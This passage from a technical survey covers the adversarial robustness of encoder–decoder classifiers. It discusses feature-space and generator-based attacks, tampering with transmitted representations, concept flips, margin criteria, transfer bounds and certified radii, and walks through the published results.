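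If g(x′) is closer to g(x_g) than the decoder margin at g(x_g), x′ gets the guide's label and the input attack succeeds. This holds for any decoder with a large enough margin there, including one trained later. Failure to match the guide this closely is much weaker evidence of robustness, because an attacker who only wants a wrong label can aim for the nearest decision boundary instead of one distant point.

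Sabour and colleagues tested this on Caffenet with 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and a budget of 10/255. They matched the representation at FC7, a late layer with 4,096 entries. Caffenet gave none of the altered images the source's label and gave 95% of them the guide's label. Several other networks gave the guide's label to between 97% and 100% of the images.

At this budget, the distance to the guide at FC7 fell to an average of 12% of the original distance between source and guide. In 71% of cases, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide. Matching was harder at the second convolutional layer, where 66% of the distance remained. These networks were undefended, but the result shows how far an induced set can extend. A barely visible change moved the FC7 representation of one photograph most of the way to that of an unrelated one.

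This effect does not require training. When the researchers gave Caffenet random orthogonal weights, the remaining distance at FC7 was again 12%, which suggests that the architecture is partly responsible. A linear approximation of the encoder doesn't explain the effect. When they replaced the encoder with its linear approximation at the source image and solved the same problem, at least 80% of the distance remained with budgets up to 25/255, compared with half or less for the real encoder. This fits the earlier finding that the path to an adversarial example crosses many linear pieces of the network.

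The method was less reliable on small or hand-drawn images, where the researchers sometimes had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed at FC7 after Caffenet was retrained to recognise photographic styles. The researchers suggest that the retraining distorted the representation, so Euclidean distance was no longer a useful target.

Feature matching suits face verification particularly well because these systems compare the representations of two photographs instead of assigning a class. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) includes feature matching among the attacks to detect, and *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) still covers it.

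### Perturbing a generator

A generator D turns a short vector z, called the latent code, into an image. Changing an early layer of the generator can lengthen a bird's beak or recolour its feathers, which may take large pixel changes. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, split the generator into two parts, D = D₂∘D₁, and add a perturbation p between them. (Their "decoder" is the generator here.) They start from an image x₀ with latent code z₀ and solve

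min over p of distance(x, x₀) subject to x = D₂(D₁(z₀) + p) and f(x) being wrong

The position of the split determines the kind of attack. If D₁ is the identity function, then x = D(z₀ + p), and the attacker changes the latent code. If D₂ is the identity function, then x = D(z₀) + p, and p is an ordinary pixel perturbation of the generated image. Splits at inner layers fall between these two extremes. On ImageNet, perturbing the first inner layer of the generator changed a bird's colour and its background. By the third layer, the changes looked almost like pixel noise.

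The inclusion argument shows when such an attack also counts as an ordinary one. If D₂ has Lipschitz constant K, the image moves by at most K‖p‖, so a successful p of length at most ε/K gives an adversarial example within the pixel budget ε of D(z₀). A longer p may also give one, but checking this requires measuring the distance between the two images. A failed attack rules out very little, because the attacker can only use images that the generator can produce.

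That restriction is a disadvantage when the aim is a small pixel change. Čermák and Adam compared their attack with the Carlini–Wagner pixel attack on MNIST, without specifying a target class. The version of their attack that minimises ℓ2 distance needed changes about 1.9 times as long as Carlini–Wagner's on an ordinary network and 1.3 times as long on an adversarially trained one. Minimising pixel distance was not their only aim, however, and their changes followed the edges of the digits instead of covering the image with noise.

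*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) starts with an encoder instead of a latent code. The method encodes an image, perturbs the result and uses a generator to turn it back into an image. Encoding the new image must approximately reproduce the perturbed representation. This condition is useful because it excludes the unreachable points that make a latent ball too pessimistic. If the encoder is the classifier's own, the perturbed representation is then close to that of an actual image, though this image may be far outside the pixel budget.

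Xu and colleagues perturbed only the mean and variance of each channel in an inner layer, which mostly control the style of the image. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier to 1.25%. The pixel distances from the original images were much larger than in standard attacks, so the result doesn't contradict the classifier's robustness to small pixel changes. It does show that this robustness gives little protection against changes of style.

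The two kinds of robustness also differ when researchers compare several classifiers. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, tested five classifiers on each of three image tasks, including some trained for robustness. Robustness to changes in the latent code went with accuracy on clean images, and not with robustness to pixel attacks. For the robust classifiers, though, the smallest successful latent changes produced images that were further from the original, both in pixels and perceptually. (Generators also have a separate use in theory, where some limits on robustness assume that a generator produced the data.)

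### Tampering with a transmitted representation

In split computing, a phone runs the encoder and sends the representation to a server, which runs the decoder. An attacker who controls the connection can add a perturbation to the representation in transit and succeeds if

h(g(x) + δ) ≠ y with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Here the latent ball contains exactly the perturbations the attacker can make. It no longer matters whether any image could produce g(x) + δ, because the server accepts any representation it receives.

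Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023) ran a large study of this threat in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*. They used VGG16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, each with and without an added layer that compresses the representation, for a total of six architectures. They tested six ways of compressing the data and ten attacks, four of which used the network's gradients. The test images were 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly. For ℓ∞ attacks, their ε is the largest change to any entry, and for ℓ2 attacks it is the mean squared change per entry.

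They concluded that representations are harder to attack than images, and that deeper representations are harder to attack than shallow ones. The table gives PGD's success rate in per cent. Each network has five blocks of layers.

| Network and budget ε | Image | After block 1 | After block 3 | After block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 0.003 | 98.8 | 50.3 | 22.3 | 6.5 |
| VGG16, 0.015 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 35.2 |
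| ResNet-152, 0.003 | 88.1 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-152, 0.015 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 7.3 |

This trend depends on the units. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, but activations have no fixed range, as the paper notes, and the rescaling described earlier would change the effect of a given ε without changing the classifier. Without a common scale, we cannot conclude from the table that deep representations are inherently safer. The trend is still relevant when an attacker faces these particular networks and can change each transmitted number by a fixed amount.

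The same figures also show that the encoders amplify input changes. At ε = 0.003, PGD succeeded on 98.8% of images when it attacked VGG16's input, but on only 50.3% when it attacked the output of the first block. If the latent ball with the same ε had contained the induced set, a latent attack could have produced the same representation as any successful input attack. So for at least 48% of the images, the input attack moved the representation outside that ball, unless PGD missed successful perturbations within it. Resistance to tampering at some radius protects against input attacks only if the encoder sensitivity is no larger than that radius.

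The researchers also claim that representations with fewer dimensions are more robust. Compressing the representation in ResNet-152 to 12 channels lowered the attack success rate and reduced accuracy only from 78.31% to 77.47%. Compressing it further to 3 channels reduced accuracy to 70.01% without improving robustness, and the 3-channel version was more vulnerable in most of these tests. The exception was one ℓ∞ attack at ε = 0.03, whose success rate fell from 79.5% to 75.0%. The researchers disregarded this difference because results vary by two or three points between runs. Their explanation is that compression helps until it starts to remove information needed for the task.

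The choice of budget could account for part of the initial gain. An ℓ2 attack on a representation with t entries has a radius of √(εt), so compression automatically weakens the attack. Going from 12 channels to 3 halves the radius. The attacks still didn't become less successful, so the 3-channel representations must have been more vulnerable to changes of a given length.

The theoretical argument by Zhang, Abdi and colleagues doesn't prove that smaller representations are harder to attack. They use a known limit on the error in estimating mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, from a finite sample. This limit grows with the number of values the representation can take. They then assume that an attack reduces the information by the full amount of the limit, but the limit concerns sampling error and doesn't include an attack budget.

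### Flipping concepts

A concept-bottleneck classifier represents its input as human-readable attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Its encoder estimates these attributes, and its decoder predicts the species from them. A natural perturbation is to flip a few attributes from present to absent or the reverse. The budget is the number of flips τ, which is the Hamming distance between the original and perturbed lists of attributes. Someone who can edit the attributes inside the classifier is in the same position as the attacker in split computing.

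In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) study a different attacker, which flips concepts inside a generator that then produces a new image for the classifier to label. This is a generator-based perturbation in which p swaps the two values that encode the presence and absence of a concept. The attack does not constrain how the classifier's own concept layer responds to the new image. For comparison, they also add noise to the generator's latent code.

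They compared a ResNet-50 with a concept-bottleneck version of the same network, using five random sets of 200 generated images on which the two agreed. One task was to classify birds into 200 species, and the generator for it had 15 concepts. Flipping one random concept changed the label of 42.7% of images for the standard classifier and 45.0% for the bottleneck. With five flips, the figures were 77.7% and 80.1%, and this was the only difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On an easier task with ten classes and 18 concepts, five flips changed fewer than 1% of labels for either classifier.

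Many of the label changes on the bird task may be correct, because a bird with five different attributes may belong to another species. The study counts every change of label as instability, so the rates it reports are not error rates. Similarity between classes had a large effect, as we would expect if some images really do cross into another class. On the ten-class task, ten flips changed about 6% of the standard classifier's labels, and adding five similar classes raised this to 21%.

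The researchers also ran APGD-CE through the generator and classifier together. These are the accuracies on the bird task in per cent:

| Space attacked and budget | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Latent code, 0.01 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| Latent code, 0.03 | 8.0 | 23.5 |
| Concepts, 0.01 | 72.0 | 60.5 |
| Concepts, 0.03 | 44.0 | 41.0 |

The bottleneck is more robust to attacks on the latent code and less robust to attacks on the concepts. All the figures are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 images. If so, the three-point difference in the last row is within sampling error, but the 15.5-point difference in the second row is not. The budgets for the two spaces use different units, so the table doesn't show that concept attacks are weaker than latent ones.

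The standard classifier had slightly stronger guarantees on the same task. The researchers added random noise to the latent code, took a majority vote over the resulting labels and calculated how far the code could move without changing the vote. At a noise level of 0.10, the average guaranteed distance was 0.103 for the standard classifier and 0.092 for the bottleneck. A similar calculation for concept flips gave an average of less than 0.01 guaranteed flips for both classifiers, so almost no bird image had a guarantee against even one flip.

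A successful concept attack produces an actual input that changes the classifier's label, but that input may be far from the original in pixel space. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the images that the generator can produce by changing its listed concepts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore state that their tests do not replace evaluation against pixel attacks.

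## How far an attack moves the representation and how much the decoder tolerates

For an input x and a budget ε, the encoder sensitivity is the largest distance that an allowed change can move the representation:

S(x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖

This is the radius of the smallest latent ball around g(x) that contains the whole induced set. Let m(x) be the decoder margin at g(x), the distance to the nearest change of label. If

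S(x) < m(x)

then no attack within the budget can change the label, because the decoder gives the same label throughout that latent ball.

The argument holds for any encoder and decoder, and the margin can differ between images, whereas Wang, Gao and Qi needed one fixed distance for all inputs. The argument guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a classifier that is wrong about the clean image stays wrong. Both S and m depend on the layer at which we split the classifier.

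### The margin of a linear decoder

For a linear decoder, the margin has a simple formula. Let y be the predicted class and j any other class. The gap between their scores at a representation z is

G_j(z) = (w_y − w_j)·z + b_y − b_j

Moving z by v changes this gap by (w_y − w_j)·v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so the gap shrinks by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖‖v‖. It therefore can't reach zero until v has length G_j(z)/‖w_y − w_j‖, and a movement straight against w_y − w_j reaches zero at exactly that length. The label changes once any gap falls below zero, so the margin is the smallest of these distances:

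m(x) = min over j ≠ y of G_j(g(x)) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

For example, if z = (3, 1) and the three classes have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and no biases, the scores are 3, 1 and −3, so the label is the first class. The score gap to the second class is 2 and the weight difference (1, −1) has length √2, so the boundary with that class is 2/√2, or about 1.41, away. The score gap to the third class is 6 and the weight difference (2, 0) has length 2, so the boundary with that class is 3 away, and the margin is the smaller distance, about 1.41.

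The label is safe if the encoder sensitivity is 1.0, but at 1.8 the criterion is inconclusive, because whether the label changes depends on the direction in which z moves. Moving z by 1.8 straight towards the second class takes it to about (1.73, 2.27), where the label changes to the second class. Moving it by 1.8 to the left takes it to (1.2, 1), where the label is still the first class. Only about a fifth of the directions in this plane cross a boundary within a distance of 1.8.

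The nearest boundary doesn't always belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, if a class trails the top score by 2 and the weight difference has length 1, its boundary is at distance 2. If another class trails by 3 and the weight difference has length 3, its boundary is at distance 1.

When the decoder is not linear, a Lipschitz constant can replace the length of the weight difference. If the score gap has Lipschitz constant L, a gap of G guarantees a margin of at least G/L. *CANDOR* (2026), which examines encoders for medical images, uses the same inequality to bound the margins any head can achieve. If a head with constant L scores two images with opposite labels on opposite sides of its threshold, each at least m from it, their representations must be at least 2m/L apart. An encoder that places images of different classes close together therefore limits the margins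 of every head fitted to it.

### Counting only movement towards the boundary

With two classes, we can make the criterion exact by counting only movement that changes the classifier's score. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors of AI-generated political video. Such a detector computes one score, w·g(x) + b, and flags the video as generated if the score reaches a threshold. The paper defines an attack's reach as the farthest it can move the representation towards the threshold, measured along w. A flagged video stays flagged under every allowed attack if and only if its distance from the threshold is at least the reach.

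The reach is exact, but it depends on the decoder's weights as well as the encoder, and finding it is the same problem as finding the best attack on the score. Encoder sensitivity is a cruder measure, but researchers can estimate it before a decoder exists.

The reach at one budget could still be used to estimate the reach at others. For detectors built on an adversarially pretrained encoder, raising the budget from 1 to 4 brightness levels increased the reach almost in proportion, by a factor of 3.8 to 4.4. Dividing each video's margin by its reach at one level therefore estimates how many levels it can withstand. In tests on about 200 videos, this predicted the share that would change label at four levels to within 11 percentage points.

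The median was 5.3 to 8.4 levels for generated videos on these detectors. For STREAM, a published detector without adversarial pretraining, it was 0.08, far below the smallest possible change to a stored pixel. Cakiroglu and colleagues conclude that the reach matters more than the margin and depends mainly on the encoder. They measured these medians with PGD, so the true values may be lower.

### Two theorems about pretrained encoders

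Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, asked what an encoder's sensitivity implies for a linear head trained later on another task. They write the classifier as f(x) = Wg(x), where g is the encoder and each row of W holds the weights for one class.

Their first theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. It has three assumptions:

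- The loss changes by at most C₁ times the change in the scores, measured in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.
- The loss is always between 0 and C₂.
- The n test images are independent draws from the data distribution, and the classifier is fixed beforehand.

Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ C₁ · L(W) · (1/n) Σ S(xᵢ) + C₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

The losses on the left are averages over the whole distribution. The average of S(xᵢ) on the right is the adversarial sensitivity score, which requires no labels. L(W) measures the size of the weights. It is the length of the longest row of W if score changes are measured in ℓ∞, the sum of the row lengths if they are measured in ℓ1, and the square root of the sum of all squared weights if they are measured in ℓ2.

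The proof starts with the extra loss that the worst attack causes on each image. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average, gives the last term of the bound and requires the independent draws and the limit C₂. The first assumption then bounds the extra loss in terms of the change in scores, and Cauchy–Schwarz, applied to each row of W, bounds that change in terms of how far the representation moves. The attack that most increases the loss may not move the representation farthest, so the proof replaces the distance that attack moves it with the maximum, S(xᵢ).

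Softmax cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, meets the first assumption with C₁ = 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. With 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 0.014 times C₂. A bound that covers only the images at hand doesn't need this term or the second and third assumptions. Nern and colleagues use that version in their experiments.

The second theorem is about labels. A prediction y is robust at x if, for every allowed δ,

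‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of |f(x)_y − f(x)_j| / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

This is the criterion S(x) < m(x) with the linear margin written out, and the proof is the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above. The inequality should be strict, because equality allows a tie between two classes. The theorem assumes a linear head but nothing about the loss or the data. Neither theorem depends on how the encoder was trained.

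### How loose the bounds are

Nern and colleagues took two adversarially trained encoders from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They froze each encoder and trained a linear head on clean images from a new task, which is called linear probing. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (six kinds of natural scene).

They then ran PGD twice on each classifier, once to increase the loss and once to move the representation as far as possible. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. The scaled loss increase in the table is the average extra loss divided by C₁L(W). By the first theorem, this ratio can't exceed the sensitivity score.

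| Encoder and new task | Scaled loss increase | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Images meeting the criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 | 84 | 56.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 92 | 16 | 0.1 |
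| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 |

The bound on the increase in loss held every time, but it was 12 to 55 times the actual increase. For the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the attack raised the loss by 0.74, while the bound allowed an increase of about 8.6. A classifier that ignores the image and gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so the bound is almost no use for judging how well this classifier performs under attack.

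Much of the slack comes from Cauchy–Schwarz, which assumes that the representation moves in the direction that most changes the scores. L(W) also adds slack. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the scores equally, so the loss stays the same, but L(W) can become arbitrarily large. The second theorem avoids this because it uses differences between rows.

The criterion for labels was more useful, though still conservative. On CIFAR-10, the classifier with the CIFAR-100 encoder labelled 42.2% of images correctly under attack, but only 13.4% met the criterion. On Intel Image, the classifier with the ImageNet encoder labelled 85.3% correctly, and 56.2% met the criterion. Every image that met it kept its label under PGD. This doesn't certify those images, because PGD gives only a lower bound on the sensitivity, and a certificate needs an upper bound, which requires other methods.

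The first theorem also gives a reason to keep the head's weights small. Nern and colleagues retrained the heads with a penalty on the squared weights. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, L(W) fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the loss increase fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The sensitivity score stayed at 0.98 because the encoder hadn't changed. For transfer from ImageNet to Intel Image, L(W) fell only from 1.4 to 1.2 and the loss increase stayed at 0.14.

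A smaller increase in the loss doesn't necessarily mean that the attack changes fewer predicted labels. Multiplying a bias-free head's weights by 0.1 makes all the scores less sensitive but leaves every predicted label the same, on both clean and attacked images. The comparison covered only losses, so it doesn't show whether the penalty improved robust accuracy.

### Predicting robustness on a new task

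Since the sensitivity score needs no labels, it might help predict whether an encoder's robustness will carry over to a new task. The ImageNet encoder scored 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, where robustness carried over well. It scored 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where robustness mostly or entirely disappeared. Nern and colleagues attribute the high scores to the difference between the photographs the encoder was trained on and these small images, which were enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels.

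Another of their experiments shows that the score is only a rough guide. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to 128 by 128 pixels instead of 256 by 256 raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57%, but the sensitivity score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, and still only 0.2% of images met the criterion. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something the score doesn't measure, such as the direction of the movement or the size of the margins.

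The original score no longer applies after fine-tuning, which trains the encoder along with the head. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder raised its sensitivity score from 0.98 to 8.93 and cut robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. On Fashion-MNIST, fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder lowered the score from 53.2 to 9.0 and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 63.5%.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, found a similar contrast across eight ImageNet encoders, seven of them trained without labels. They ranked the encoders by how much accuracy each lost under attack, once on ImageNet and once on new tasks. With linear probing, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 for attacks tailored to each image, where 1 means identical rankings. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.12 for these attacks but still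 0.88 for universal perturbations, which apply one change to every image. Eight encoders are few for a correlation, but the first two results are what we would expect if robustness to tailored attacks depends largely on the encoder, which fine-tuning alters.

### Reducing the movement and enlarging the margin

The criterion suggests two ways to make a classifier more robust. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) tried them separately, using three large pretrained speech encoders and four tasks, including recognising spoken commands and identifying speakers. For each task, the representation is a weighted mixture of the encoder's layers, which is passed to a linear head.

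They first trained the encoders so that attacks would move every layer's representation less, without knowing which mixture a later task would use. They then froze the encoder and the mixture and adjusted only the head, adding a reward for large decoder margins on clean recordings. The attacker could add noise with an ℓ2 norm up to about 3% of the recording's. A recording counted as robust only if its label stayed correct under four attacks, two of which targeted the margin and the movement directly.

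These are the average changes for one encoder, Wav2Vec2, compared with the standard encoder and an ordinary head. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Training | Movement under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise the final layer only | −37.5% | −3.0 | +22.6 |
| Stabilise all layers | −81.8% | −2.1 | +43.8 |
| Stabilise all layers and enlarge margins | −82.2% | −3.2 | +48.0 |
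| The variant with the least movement | −93.2% | −20.8 | +13.5 |

Enlarging the margins raised robust accuracy by 4.2 points, while attacks moved the representation about as far as before, so changing the head helped independently of the encoder. Most of the overall gain came from the encoder, whereas in Khan and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, changing the head helped almost as much as improving the encoder.

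The last row shows why a small movement is not enough. An encoder can reduce the movement by shrinking all its activations or by mapping different inputs to similar points, but both also reduce the head's margins. To discourage this, Mousavi and colleagues penalised moving clean representations away from those of the original encoder. They use movement and margin as diagnostics rather than to predict robust accuracy, because an attack can leave the predicted label unchanged even when the criterion is not met.

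### Comparing movement between networks

Representations have no common unit, so we can't judge which of two networks is more robust by comparing a movement of 2 in one with a movement of 5 in the other. The same problem affects layers within one network. Mousavi and colleagues therefore divided each layer's movement by the typical size of its activations in the original encoder. They kept that scale fixed during training so that a retrained encoder couldn't improve its score just by making its activations larger.

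A ratio of two movements can still depend on the scale of the representation. Çağatan and colleagues divided the average movement of the class scores by the average movement of the representation to judge whether a failure came from the head or the encoder. Enlarging the representation tenfold and correcting for it in the head leaves the class scores unchanged but makes this ratio ten times smaller. The judgement given by their fixed cut-offs of 0.67 and 1.5 therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

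Three ways of rescaling a classifier leave all its predicted labels unchanged. We can multiply all coordinates of the representation by one factor and undo this in the head, multiply each coordinate by its own factor and undo that in the head, or multiply all the scores by a positive constant. The table shows which quantities stay the same under each rescaling.

| Quantity | One factor for all coordinates | A different factor for each | Scores multiplied by a constant |
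|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, S | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Score gap | Same | Same | Changes |
| Movement divided by margin, S/m | Same | Changes | Same |
| Largest drop in a score gap, divided by the clean gap | Same | Same | Same |

S/m is the natural ratio for comparing networks, since a value below 1 means the attack cannot change the label. Stretching some coordinates more than others can still change this ratio, as in the earlier example where the decoder ignored one coordinate. The ratio in the last row, the reach divided by the margin, stays the same under all three changes because it uses only scores. But it has the same drawback of mixing the encoder's contribution with the decoder's.

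The choice of scale can matter a great deal in practice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, wanted to know which of 42 frozen vision encoders with linear heads only seemed robust because the attack was too short. One of them, a ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct labels under PGD with 10 steps but 8.4% with 200 steps. (The "budget" in the paper's title is the number of steps. The allowed size of the change was the same.)

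For each image, they took the drop in the score gap under 10-step PGD and subtracted the drop from a single gradient step. They divided this difference by the largest drop predicted by a linear approximation at the clean image. For an ℓ2 budget, that is ε times the length of the gap's gradient. An encoder's median ratio predicted how much robustness it would lose between 10 and 200 steps, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. Without the division, the correlation was 0.58. Dividing by the clean score gap instead gave 0.49, even though that ratio is also unaffected by all three changes in the table.

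### Margin consistency

The criterion requires running an attack on each image to estimate the encoder sensitivity. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) asked in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* whether one can identify vulnerable predictions from the decoder's scores on the clean image alone.

They compare two distances. The input margin d_in(x) is the size of the smallest input change that alters the label. The logit margin d_out(x) is the gap between the two highest scores. It is proportional to the decoder margin if all the weight vectors are equally far from each other. A classifier is margin-consistent if the two margins put all inputs in the same order:

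d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) ⇔ d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂) for all x₁ and x₂

Ngnawé and colleagues prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for the logit margin to separate vulnerable images from robust ones perfectly at every budget. If the input margin and logit margin rank the images in the same order, the threshold can be the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin. Every other vulnerable image falls at or below it, and every robust image falls above it. If the margins rank two images in opposite orders, there is a budget at which only one of them is vulnerable. Its logit margin is at least as large as the other's, so no threshold can flag it without also flagging the robust one.

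A Lipschitz encoder doesn't guarantee that an image with a larger input margin also has a larger decoder margin. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant K, the decoder margin is at most K times the input margin, but it can be much smaller. With K = 10, two images with input margins of 1 and 2 have decoder margins of at most 10 and 20. Those margins could be 8 and 3, which reverses their order.

The researchers suggest that margin consistency arises when the encoder stretches distances by about the same factor near every image, at least in the direction of the nearest boundary. The encoder that multiplied one input value by 10 and the other by 0.1 does not meet this condition. An image 0.1 from a boundary in the first direction has a decoder margin of 1, while an image 5 from a boundary in the second has a decoder margin of 0.5.

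They tested 32 adversarially trained models, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, using all 10,000 test images from each dataset. They estimated the input margin with FAB, an attack that looks for the nearest point with a different label. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 0.75 means about seven pairs in eight are in the same order.

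On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 19 models had a τ between 0.68 and 0.82. On CIFAR-100, the range was 0.74 to 0.85. In smaller tests, τ ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 for five ImageNet models and from 0.66 to 0.80 for ten CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 attacks. Agreement was unrelated to robust accuracy. For example, one CIFAR-100 model had a τ of 0.83 but a robust accuracy of 19%.

No model was perfectly consistent, so a threshold on the logit margin makes mistakes. For the models with high agreement, a threshold set to catch 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust images. Using a threshold could still save a lot of computation, because attacking only 500 images to set it was enough to closely estimate most models' robust accuracy on the whole test set.

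The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 had τ values of 0.28 and 0.43, and the threshold flagged about 83% of their robust images. Both were trained with methods designed to increase the input margin. That may be a coincidence, since an ℓ2 model trained with one of these methods had a τ of 0.66. Using the exact decoder margin raised the two values only to 0.32 and 0.45, so unequal distances between weight vectors were not the main cause of the low values.

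The representations of these two models contained more information about the input margin than the linear head's scores did. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the input margin from the representation, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had measured with attacks. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62.

Margin consistency is of little use for a network without adversarial training, because nearly every image is vulnerable and there are few robust ones to distinguish. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to classifying lung tumours, repeats this restriction. Margin consistency might also disappear after very long training. In an extreme state called neural collapse, all images of a class have the same representation and therefore the same logit margin, however different their input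 margins are.

Margin consistency relies on the encoder stretching distances about equally near every image. CivicBench partly corrects for uneven stretching by dividing each video's margin by its own reach, which accounts for the stretching near that video but requires running one attack on it.

Neither approach can verify an input that an attacker has already altered. The adversarial examples in Ngnawé and colleagues' tests had very small logit margins, so the threshold would have flagged them. However, the margins were small because FAB stops almost as soon as it crosses the boundary. An attacker with perturbation budget left can go further and produce a wrong label with a larger margin. The researchers left such attacks to future work.

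## Certificates built from an encoder and a decoder

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the label of a given input. Building one from an encoder and a decoder requires a proved limit on how far such a perturbation can move the representation, and a distance within which the decoder's label cannot change.

Suppose the decoder gives the same label to every point within r of g(x), and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L on the ball of radius R around x. By the same inclusion argument as for the latent ball, the label is safe against every perturbation shorter than

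min(r/L, R)

Khan and colleagues prove the r/L part as a composition theorem. The certificate also needs the limit R because a local constant is guaranteed to hold only inside its ball. With r = 2 and L = 4, r/L is 0.5, but if the constant holds only within 0.3 of x, the certified radius is 0.3.

### The nearest-ellipsoid decoder

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, take a pretrained encoder and fit a Gaussian distribution to the representations of each class. The mean μ_k is the centre of class k, and the covariance matrix Σ_k describes how widely the class spreads in each direction, so the contours of the distribution are ellipsoids. If π_k is the share of training images in class k, the decoder computes the score

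s_k(z) = −(z − μ_k)ᵀΣ_k⁻¹(z − μ_k) − log det Σ_k + 2 log π_k

and chooses the class with the highest score. The first term is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z is from the centre relative to the spread of the class in that direction. The second term penalises widely spread classes, and the third favours common ones. Statisticians call this rule quadratic discriminant analysis. No rule is more accurate on clean data if the classes really are Gaussian with these parameters.

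The safe distance r has a closed form. Let y be the class with the highest score and m its lead over the second-highest. Moving z by v changes the lead of y over class k by exactly

vᵀW_k v − 2u_k·v

where W_k = Σ_k⁻¹ − Σ_y⁻¹ and u_k = Σ_y⁻¹(z − μ_y) − Σ_k⁻¹(z − μ_k). Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of any W_k, and c the length of the longest u_k. The first term is then at least λ‖v‖², and by Cauchy–Schwarz the second lowers the lead by at most 2c‖v‖. Every lead therefore stays at or above m + λ‖v‖² − 2c‖v‖. Setting this to zero and solving for ‖v‖ gives

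r = m / (c + √(c² + max(−λ, 0)·m))

If λ is positive, the formula ignores the helpful curvature and reduces to m/2c.

For example, a one-dimensional representation might have two equally common classes, one with mean 0 and variance 1 and the other with mean 4 and variance 4. At z = 0 the scores are 0 and about −5.39, so m = 5.39. With c = 1 and λ = −0.75, the formula gives r = 1.66, which is exactly where the label changes. With more dimensions or more classes, r can be smaller than the true decoder margin, because the worst curvature and the worst slope may belong to different directions or classes.

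### Where the encoder's constant belongs

Dividing r by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant L gives the radius for the input:

r/L = m / (L·(c + √(c² + max(−λ, 0)·m)))

The paper's main theorem has a misprint here. It applies the factor L to the square root but not to c. The proof in the appendix correctly multiplies the whole bracket by L, but adds a stray factor of λ that would make the radius negative whenever λ is negative.

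For any L above 1, the misprinted formula overstates the input radius, though always by less than a factor of two. In the example above, an encoder with L = 5 has a correct radius of 0.33, but the printed formula gives 0.44. A perturbation of 0.44 could move the representation by 2.2, well past the boundary at 1.66. Emmanouilidis and colleagues do not state which version of the formula their experiments used.

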